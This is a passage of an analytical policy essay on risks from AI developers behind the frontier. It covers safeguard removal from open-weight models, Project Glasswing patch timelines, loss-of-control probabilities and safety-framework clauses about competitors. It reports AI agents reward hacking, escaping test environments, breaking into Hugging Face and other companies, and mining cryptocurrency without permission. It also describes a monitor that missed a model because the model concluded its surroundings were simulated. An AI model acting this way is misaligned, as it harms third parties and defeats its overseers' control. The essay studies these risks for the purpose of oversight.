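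Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders, and Anthropic argues that defenders need access to capable models as these abilities spread. It proposes that trusted defenders get access first, that governments independently test sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors, and that developers be expected to put safeguards around advanced cyber skills. As the Hugging Face case shows, a defender who needs help immediately may not yet be approved for access under this plan, or may find that the safeguards block legitimate work. Leading developers could reduce that problem by verifying more defenders in advance, but Z.ai has no similar way to keep attackers from using a model that anyone can download.

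### Partial remedies

Stronger refusals help least against the people who pose the greatest risk. Z.ai spent part of its two-week delay strengthening safeguards, but removing nearly all the refusals then cost a few thousand dollars. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that still work when users can alter the weights.

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering took less than 1% of the total computation. The filtered models did much worse on questions about such threats but no worse on unrelated tasks. Further training on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, meant to restore the knowledge, still left them with less of it than ordinary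 models. This protection lasted more than ten times as long under such training as protections added only after a model's main training.

That much retraining takes about 10^19 calculations, at the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. A single modern processor can do this in less than a day, for tens of dollars. An attacker would find it harder to assemble the text and know which of it is correct, so filtering hinders novices more than experts. Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could use dangerous material that they included in its prompt, and a model with a search tool might find such material by itself.

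Filtering is harder in cybersecurity because the knowledge needed to attack a program overlaps with the knowledge needed to write and repair one. Moonshot's reduced version of Kimi K3.1 Pro lost only 9.5 percentage points on the company's own cyber test, a smaller effect than filtering had in biology. Z.ai trained its model specifically on cyber tasks. Another developer can still choose not to, though it would give up some of the defensive value that Z.ai advertises.

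Another approach is to train a model so that altering it later either damages it or has little effect. Early results looked promising, but Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that published methods often failed after small changes to the attack. A safeguard has to withstand every variation, including those that people invent after release, so claims of resistance deserve little trust until outsiders have tried hard to defeat the safeguard. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to measure, before release, how hard it is to strip each model's safeguards, and to publish the result.

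The group also asks websites to hide altered models from search results if they fail an independent test, and to verify the identity of anyone who wants one of those models. Hugging Face replied that it moderates its site, that removing refusals doesn't make a model harmful, and that some of the proposals are incompatible with open research. Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 supports part of that reply. Restrictions on one large site would mainly slow casual users, since people can share copies elsewhere.

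A developer can also test the version that attackers will eventually have. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers trained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattack. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this model was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 and only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI used this finding in its decision to publish. DeepSeek's plan to test models without its online protections applies part of the same idea, but those models still have their trained refusals. A laggard also has to remove the refusals and try to improve the model's dangerous skills before it publishes the weights, because it can't take them back afterward.

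## Is the lead time long enough to build defences?

People have to prepare for a dangerous capability before a laggard publishes a model that has it. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available for this an *adaptation buffer*. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should plan for the spread of capabilities and use the months before it to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) sorts the possible preparations into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models in cyberattack capability as "preparation time" for defenders.

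The case for worrying less about laggards depends heavily on this interval. Four things have to happen during it:

1. Somebody detects the capability, usually the company that built the model.
2. That company warns the people who can do something about it.
3. Those people build a defence, such as a corrected version of a program.
4. Everyone at risk puts the defence in place.

Each step in building defences depends on the one before, so the durations add up. A careful leading developer can speed up detection and warning, but can do little for a hospital that can't switch off its machines to install an update.

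### Project Glasswing

The clearest test so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to about 50 organisations instead of the public. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among them. The scheme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let these partners find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had an equally good model. Around 28 August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was about as good as Mythos Preview at attacking browsers, so the partners had about 143 days.

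Detection and warning went well. Anthropic recognised the danger of Claude Mythos Preview before announcing it, and an independent test soon supported that assessment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the test's simulated 32-step break-in, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would defeat a well-defended system.

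Companies that own their code also started building defences quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of patches into a release. The update gives no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

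### From finding a flaw to fixing it

More is known about open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. The table shows the progress made by 22 May in dealing with the flaws that the model rated as serious.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
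| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Nobody had checked 175 of the 530 reports, because some maintainers asked to receive everything at once. Others asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and Anthropic expected many more patches within the 90 days that finders customarily wait before publishing flaws.

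By Anthropic's own count, few of the flaws its scan found have been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analysed the company's public ledger as of 2 November, when the scan had produced 37,966 findings of all severities and the ledger marked 217 as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* also concludes that new models have sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair.

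The 217 fixes are about 0.6% of all findings, but most of those findings were unchecked candidates that no maintainer had seen. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told maintainers about 5,083 flaws on its public list, excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings, and that 217 of these (4.3%) were fixed. Even 4.3% is probably too low, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the list marked as fixed. The list also omits the partners' own code, where repairs went faster.

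Another 1,654 findings were duplicates. Garrity warns that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else will find and fix the flaw first. That would be good for defence, but if another defender could find the flaw, an attacker might have found it too.

Checking findings takes up much of the time. In October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It then launched a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and check them themselves, which shifts the work to them but doesn't reduce it. By November the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and left nine undecided. Curl is an unusually hard case because people have audited its code so heavily, so the share of false alarms may be lower elsewhere.

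By a rough estimate, 143 days gives defenders little time. Suppose checking and reporting a flaw takes four weeks (an invented figure), writing the patch takes two, and users take three months to install it. The three-month figure comes from Moody's, which reported in October 2026 that exploited flaws typically take that long to patch. That adds up to 132 days, so defenders would have had to find a flaw in the first 11 days to close it everywhere before Z.ai published. If Moody's three months already include writing the patch, they would have had 25 days.

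Installing patches slowly is especially dangerous because attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Anthropic's experiments showed that the smaller version of GLM-5.3 could turn public information about known flaws into a working attack within hours. People who find flaws usually withhold the details for about 45 days after a patch appears, but users typically need about twice that long to install it.

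### Who got the head start?

Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That gave the new organisations 87 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. At the pace assumed above, that was too little time to patch even one flaw everywhere it occurred. Companies that repair their own code work faster. Customers of a security tool based on one of Anthropic's public models patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

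About 200 organisations is still a tiny share of those at risk. Other organisations benefit when a partner repairs software they also use, but only after they install the update. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised applying security updates regularly, controlling who can access systems, configuring them securely and keeping detailed logs. None of this requires access to a restricted model, so a small hospital with staff to do the work could have started in April.

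Some equipment is unlikely ever to be patched. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Now Finds the Bugs Faster Than We Can Fix Them*, an opinion piece, describes a water utility running a controller certified in 2011 and a hospital using an infusion pump from a company that has changed hands twice. Often there is no source code to repair and no supplier to ask for a fix. AI systems at a contest in August 2025 wrote patches in 45 minutes on average, but that speed doesn't help the owners of such equipment.

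### Was the capability overstated?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. If it was no better than models already on sale, withholding it gave defenders no extra time, and a developer behind the frontier that matched it would have added little risk. Schneier also finds it odd that so few flaws had been patched, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details.

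Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from building an attack on it. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of building attacks, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead of the trend. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they saw results from an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one the partners received.

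The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used as examples. Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms, though, which matters when checking is the bottleneck.

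Epoch AI's distinction makes Glasswing look better than the count of fixes does. Attackers need to build working attacks, and Anthropic kept the best model for this from them for almost five months. Defenders mostly need to find and repair flaws, and those outside the project could already look for flaws with public models. Being left out therefore hindered defenders less than it hindered attackers. Most defenders instead lacked people to check and install the repairs, which Anthropic's restrictions could not provide.

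Anthropic's restraint gave defenders time to prepare, and that time ended when Z.ai published its model. Z.ai's two-week delay accounted for about a tenth of the 143 days. If Z.ai had waited another three months, defenders would have had over 50% more time, provided that no other developer published an equally capable model first.

### Why biology takes longer

Software companies can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but protecting people against disease involves factories, clinical trials and public cooperation. The table compares some actual durations.

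| Defence | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Writing a patch for a serious flaw in the open-source scan | 2 weeks on average |
| Patching a flaw that attackers exploit | About 3 months |
| Covid-19 vaccine, from the virus's genetic sequence to American authorisation | 11 months |
| Covid-19 vaccine, from the sequence to a first dose for half the world's people | Nearly 2 years |
| American hospitals' supply of disposable respirators, from the Covid-19 emergency to official advice to stop reusing them | 14 months |
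| American policy on screening DNA orders, from voluntary guidance to a condition of federal research funding | 14 years |

The Covid-19 vaccine was developed far faster than the previous record holder, the mumps vaccine, which took about four years in the 1960s. Another defence is screening DNA orders, in which companies that make DNA check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen. The United States issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010 and adopted a policy tying it to federal research funding in 2024, but a presidential order sent the policy back for revision the next year. Political delay accounts for much of the 14 years between the guidance and the policy, so a government that treated screening as urgent could move faster.

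The vaccine times are also counted from when the virus is known. Glasswing's partners could use a model to find the actual flaws in their programs, so they knew what to repair. But a leading developer that discovers its model can help make pathogens doesn't learn which pathogen an attacker will choose. Defenders then have to rely on measures that work against many pathogens, such as DNA screening, respirators, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks. They can start on these before any model is dangerous, but if they wait for a leading developer's warning, a lead time of a few months will rarely be enough.

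The lead time may already be over for some kinds of help with biological weapons. Open-weight models have overtaken the closed models of mid-2025 in general ability, including Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with stricter protections as a precaution. Nobody has established that Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon, but if it could, a model without safeguards probably can now. Most of the slow defences in the table are still incomplete.

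### One lag, several values of v(L)

The durations for software and biology imply a different v(L), the share of vulnerability left after L months, for each target. A simple way to describe it has three quantities:

- d is the number of months before anyone has a usable defence;
- h is the number of months that users then take to halve the vulnerability that the defence can remove;
- f is the share that the defence will never remove.

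Until d months have passed, v(L) is 1. After that,

v(L) = f + (1 − f) × 2^(−(L − d)/h)

The values of d, h and f below are invented, though they roughly follow the durations above.

| Target or defence | d | h | f | v after 5 months | v after 12 months | v after 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Company servers | 1.5 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
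| Devices that nobody can patch | – | – | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Screening of DNA orders | 24 | 12 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

A five-month lead time is easily long enough to protect the browser but too short to improve DNA screening. Seven more months would cut the servers' remaining vulnerability by nearly three quarters, but would not yet help with the unpatchable devices or biology. Persuading a developer behind the frontier to wait six more months before releasing a model that is good at cyberattacks might therefore prevent a lot of harm. The same delay would achieve little for a model that can help make pathogens, unless the developer used the time to remove that capability.

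Averaging these values would make the world look safer than it is, because attackers choose their targets. Someone who wants to shut down hospitals won't keep attacking updated browsers if the infusion pumps are still vulnerable. For that attacker, the most relevant v is the highest one among the targets where an attack would do enough damage.

### Old capabilities and newer defences

A capability that spreads before defences are ready may stay dangerous for years. In an openly speculative post, *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) argues that better safeguards on future models can't undo the spread of dangerous models already released. By 2035, people may easily get round the protections on today's leading models or have open equivalents, and a biological weapon will be just as deadly as it is now.

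The usual argument that the lead time is long enough is that defenders will have much better models by the time laggards catch up. When a laggard matches Mythos Preview, leaders have already moved on to Mythos 5 or something newer, and defenders can use it to look for everything the older model could find. Attackers can't use a flaw once everyone has repaired it, so an old model's cyberattack skills lose value as software improves. Defences against pathogens don't improve automatically in this way, because people remain susceptible to a new virus until they have been exposed or vaccinated.

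Better models help most when defenders lack knowledge, but Glasswing's maintainers mainly lacked time. A stronger model that only finds flaws adds to their backlog of repairs, while one that also checks each finding and writes a reliable patch would reduce it. Someone must still make sure the patch doesn't break anything and then install it.

Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, raises the more basic difficulty that some flaws can't be identified from the code alone, because they depend on what people want the program to do. An AI model can't tell whether a nurse should be able to open a certain record unless it knows the hospital's rules, and nobody has written all such rules down. Modern programs also exchange data with programs at other organisations, which don't share their code, so no defender can check the whole system. Saxe adds that fixing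 every flaw still wouldn't stop all cyberattacks.

Defenders can sometimes protect software they can't fix. The opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine recommends changing how a program is arranged in memory each time it runs, so that an attack written for the usual arrangement fails even though the flaw remains. This doesn't require the program's source code, so it could lower f for some old devices. But owners still need to know which programs they are running, and many don't.

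*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major attack, and makes nine falsifiable predictions. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper defined such an attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. He expects it to involve either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards. He considers a closed model with a complete set of modern safeguards very secure against consistent misuse, though not perfectly so.

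This prediction applies more to most laggards than to most leaders, because laggards publish most of the strong open-weight models. It is still a forecast, and its damage threshold is far below the harm an engineered pandemic would cause.

Casper put open models about six months behind the frontier and expected one to match the cyber skills of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol around Christmas 2026. He thought a period of disruption might follow but didn't claim it would be permanent. He was less certain about biological and chemical attacks, because researchers publish less about them and no major AI-assisted attack has happened. He did mention an attack in India in which people had consulted AI models about making substances such as ricin, a poison. Some would-be attackers are therefore already trying to use AI, but the case doesn't show how much the models helped them.

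## Can a laggard lose control of a system that the leaders kept under control?

An AI system can act against its developer's intentions without a malicious user telling it to. About misuse, a laggard can argue that attackers already had the same help elsewhere, or that defenders had months to prepare. Neither argument works well for loss of control, because the danger comes from the laggard's own system.

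How dangerous a laggard's system is depends on what it can do, how well it is *aligned* (whether it tries to do what its developer wants) and how well the developer contains it, for example with isolated machines and monitoring. Its absolute capability matters, however far ahead the leaders are. Their advantage becomes relevant only if the system escapes and somebody has to find and stop it.

Laggards can benefit from some of the leaders' work by copying published training methods, learning from reported failures, and running software whose flaws the leaders' models have already found. But a laggard trains a different model and runs it on different machines under different staff, so a leader's success in controlling its own system is only indirect evidence about whether the laggard can control its own.

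### Danger before release

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) consider what could happen when companies hand most of their research to AI agents. An agent with the wrong goals might falsify a safety experiment, fail to report harmful behaviour in another model, or use the company's computers for unapproved research. It might also copy itself onto the internet and keep improving there, becoming extremely dangerous only months or years later. A system that was behind the frontier when it escaped might therefore catch up later.

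The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and several of its authors work at Chinese universities and laboratories. They set two deadlines as goals for developers:

- By the time a company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers, it should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its systems, and be able to detect agents that misuse its computing power.
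- By the time AI agents could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with little human help, it should tell its government about any catastrophic risks that emerge, and be able to stop both outsiders and its own AI systems from stealing its software.

Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take over two years to prepare. A laggard that starts preparing them only when a leader needs them may have just a few months before it needs them too.

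Outsiders would have trouble checking whether a laggard had its system under control. Clymer and colleagues reported in 2025 that the British and American testing institutes assessed models only before release and had no way to track models used internally. California's rule on reporting risks from internal use does not apply to many laggards.

Leading developers can have internal models that the public doesn't know about. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. People know about the model only because Anthropic chose to describe it in a risk report, where it also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment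 from "very low" to "low".

### Repeated chances

In *marginal risk is bs*, Krueger calls each additional frontier system "one more chance to mess it up". How much risk each system adds depends on whether the developers' failures are independent.

Suppose k developers each have a chance p of losing control of a system in a given period. Each avoids it with a chance of 1 − p. If the failures are independent, the chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one loss of control is

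1 − (1 − p)^k

At the other extreme, all the failures have one shared cause, such as a flaw in a training method that everyone uses. Then either every developer fails or none does, and the total stays at p. In between, there may be a chance c of a shared failure and a separate chance q at each developer, which gives

1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)^k

The table assumes that each developer's risk is about 1%. In the middle column, half of that risk is shared (c and q are both 0.5%).

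| Developers | Independent failures | Half the risk shared | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 1.49% | 1.00% |
| 3 | 2.97% | 1.99% | 1.00% |
| 6 | 5.85% | 3.45% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 9.56% | 5.36% | 1.00% |

Williams and colleagues say that if one risky model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, two such models could double that chance. This is nearly right if the models fail independently, but wrong if their failures have a single cause. They also warn that several escaped systems might interact, for example by exchanging code or amplifying each other's harmful behaviour, which could make the outcome worse than this calculation suggests.

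Additional developers can still add to the expected harm when their failures share a cause. If each of six developers has a 1% chance of losing control of a system, the expected number of escaped systems is 0.06 whether or not the failures are independent. A shared cause makes an escape less likely, but all six systems escape at once when it happens. The other five make no difference if one would have killed everyone, but in a smaller catastrophe six could do much more damage than one.

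Developers also differ in how careful they are. If three leaders each have a 0.2% risk, three laggards each have a 1% risk, and these risks are independent, the combined risk is 3.55%. Without the laggards, it would be 0.60%.

### Do similar methods fail together?

Leading companies and laggards build similar systems. In post-training, both use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. A known weakness of this method is *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to get the reward by cheating. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the break-in (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

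Anthropic then tested whether cheating in training could cause this kind of behaviour. It deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

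Both findings suggest that developers who use similar methods will have partly correlated failures. But the experiment also shows that a developer's care changes the result. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged over 10% of the tasks for problems such as cheating or broken instructions. A laggard that skips this work could get a much less aligned model from the same basic method. The middle column of the table is therefore more realistic than either extreme, though nobody knows how much of the risk is shared.

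The answer also affects how much reassurance a laggard can take from a leader's record. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the usual methods make every system at a certain level of capability try to escape. A careful leader would stop 90% of such escapes and a careless laggard would stop half, so their risks are 1% and 5%. (All these figures are invented.) Now the leader runs its system for months and nothing escapes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the tendency exists falls only to

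(0.1 × 0.1 was the chance of an escape, so) 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) = 9.1%

In the remaining fraction, 0.1 × 0.9 is the chance that the tendency exists but the leader stops it, and the final 0.9 is the chance that the tendency doesn't exist. The laggard's risk falls only from 5% to about 4.5%, because the leader's precautions would probably have prevented an escape even if the tendency existed.

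The leader's record is more informative if the leader also looks for failed attempts. If its monitoring has a 90% chance of revealing the tendency but finds nothing, the chance that the tendency exists falls to 1.1%, and the laggard's risk falls to about 0.5%. A laggard that relies on a leader's experience therefore needs the leader to look for failed attempts and publish what it finds.

### Could the leaders contain a laggard's system?

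Leaders reach each dangerous level of capability first, so if capability alone causes a disaster, it will probably happen at a leader. This is one reason some people worry less about laggards. But if care can prevent the disaster, the leaders may pass that level safely, and the careless developers behind them would then account for most of the remaining risk.

Another reply is that the leaders' stronger systems could detect or contain a weaker one that escaped. A leader may also have far more computing power than an escaped system could obtain. Defenders may not need a stronger system, since Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents and investigated it with GLM-5.2.

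But this reply assumes that the leaders' systems are safe enough to use against another AI system, and that somebody notices the escape in time. Most of the evidence on detection comes from developers watching their own models. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents, but a monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying case because it accepted the model's conclusion that its surroundings were simulated.

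A leader can't read the reasoning of a system that runs on a laggard's machines, let alone one that has moved to machines nobody knows about. The leader would have to infer the escape from attacks or unusual activity, and might need permission from other companies or governments to act. Some harm would be irreversible by then, since shutting down the system wouldn't contain a pathogen that somebody had already released with its help.

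The most ambitious reply is that the first developer with a decisive advantage will settle the outcome, after which laggards hardly matter. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a version of this in which the United States runs a national project to take control of AI development worldwide. The project would have to:

- keep its lead over other countries;
- avoid building misaligned systems that escape its control;
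- turn its lead in AI into a decisive advantage;
- avoid war, the spread of its technology to terrorists, and a seizure of power by its own leaders.

If the first three were independent, an 80% chance of succeeding at each would give only a 51% chance of succeeding at all of them. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier development. They consider such a project unacceptably dangerous, and think loss of control is the default outcome if anyone soon builds AI far beyond human ability. Readers who are more optimistic about alignment will give the project better odds.

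If the winning leader's system is misaligned, laggards don't matter, but only because the catastrophe has already happened. If a leader pauses to make its system safer, a laggard may catch up before any developer has won.

### The incidents of 2026

The leaders did not keep their systems fully under control in 2026. The table draws on the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the companies' own reports and, for Alibaba, the Hindustan Times's *‘Significant loss of control’*.

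| Developer | What its models did | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems | Internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards |
| Anthropic | Gained access to outsiders' systems in four incidents | Cyber tests without the usual safeguards, connected to the internet by mistake |
| Google | Broke into three companies | Cyber tests by the contractor Irregular |
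| Meta | Broke into one company | Cyber test by Irregular, connected to the internet by mistake |
| Alibaba | Tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission | Research on its ROME agent, noted in December 2025 |

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the OpenAI case a significant loss of control. OpenAI could still stop the agents once it knew what they were doing, so it had not lost control in the strictest sense. Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. The incidents are better evidence about how control can fail than about how likely a catastrophe is.

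The incidents also weren't independent. One partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and Irregular says the Meta case involved a problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A laggard that hired the same contractor could have had the same accident, while one that did its own testing would have avoided that mistake but might have made others.

### Capability or carelessness?

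Some critics blame the incidents on poor security, and the companies' own findings partly support this view. OpenAI ran the tests without the protections it uses in its public products. In its later simulations of the situation, using ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An OpenAI team had also seen early signs in late May, but the leaders of the later security response did not know how significant those signs were. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

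Alignment mattered as well. In a simulated version of its most serious incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Capability alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Mythos 5.1 did much better despite being a newer model. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

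The harm a developer's carelessness can cause still depends on how capable its model is. A model that can't break into anything does little damage when somebody connects it to the internet by mistake. One of Anthropic's incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. By June, GLM-5.2 had similar cyber capabilities to the released version of that model, so at least one laggard has probably passed the level at which such accidents become possible. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to match its own agents' capabilities soon.

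Leaders had most of the known incidents in the table, but they also run more powerful models and probably many more tests, so the table doesn't show that they are the main danger. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found six in which a model had reached outsiders' systems. At that rate, a laggard that was just as careless and ran 1,000 similar tests would probably see no such cases (the expected number is 0.04).

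Laggards may also have had incidents that nobody found or reported. The Office of Rep. Casar, an American congressman, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that one incident went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August because its first search missed it. Google confirmed its cases after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

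Suppose there is a 50% chance that a laggard has had a similar incident, and a 10% chance that it would find and disclose such an incident if it had one. If it reports nothing, the chance that it has had an incident falls only to 47%. With a 90% chance of finding and disclosing an incident, silence would lower that figure to 9%. Silence from a company that rarely publishes safety results is therefore weak evidence that its systems are under control.

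The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what outside investigators would need to find out after an incident, including which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the model would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and would need deep access to the developer. Anthropic has agreed to such an investigation.

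Laggards that publish their weights make part of this work easier. Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders could build a similar simulation and run GLM-5.3 in it without Z.ai's permission. If GLM-5.3 took harmful actions much more often than leading models of similar capability, that would be direct evidence that laggards' systems are less well aligned. The test would not show how well Z.ai contains the models it hasn't released.

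## Does a laggard's defection weaken the leaders' restraint?

A laggard can raise the risk of catastrophe even if nobody misuses its model and the model never escapes. When a careless company gains ground, the leaders may decide that their own precautions are too burdensome or achieve too little.

### Clauses about competitors

Some leaders have reserved the right to respond in this way. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six companies took competitors' models into account in their safety frameworks. The table compares four of them.

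| Company and date | What would have to be true | What the company might do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions | Consult governments |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the total risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate |
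| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and no comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards in that area | Confirm the facts rigorously, add no meaningful risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security are about as capable as its own | Lower its security level | None in the clause itself |
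| Meta, February 2025 | The catastrophe in question could happen without Meta's model | Treat its model as below the critical threshold | None in the definition itself |

Anthropic wrote its first clause for a crisis, but a careless competitor was enough to trigger the 2025 version. That competitor could be a laggard, because the thresholds are fixed levels of capability. If Z.ai's GLM-5.3 reached OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattack, OpenAI could consider weaker safeguards for its own models at that level. *Path to Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level. OpenAI would find it much harder to justify weaker safeguards for Astra, because Astra can do things that GLM-5.3 can't. If laggards stay several months behind, the clause mostly threatens the safeguards on the leaders' older models.

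Google DeepMind went further in February 2025, when it said its decision to adopt its own precautions might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but still argues that some precautions do society little good unless the whole industry takes them. According to METR, Meta has promised to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if it can't reduce the risk. That promise lapses if a rival's model already makes the same catastrophe possible.

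Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it appeared. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on its legal duties, which was still based on its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). Three months later the company was rewriting that framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI could use the rewrite to tighten or drop the clause.

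### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the clause that let the company lower its demanding future safeguards if competitors did without them. Anthropic now starts from more modest safeguards and will add to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it already had. But it dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also turned a future commitment to protect its weights against theft by states into a recommendation for the whole industry. This could directly help laggards, who could catch up by stealing a leader's model.

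Anthropic now makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of them, one for when it has a clear lead and one for when its competitors are careful, apply only to "highly capable" models. For now, it defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

- **A clear lead.** If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay its work until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
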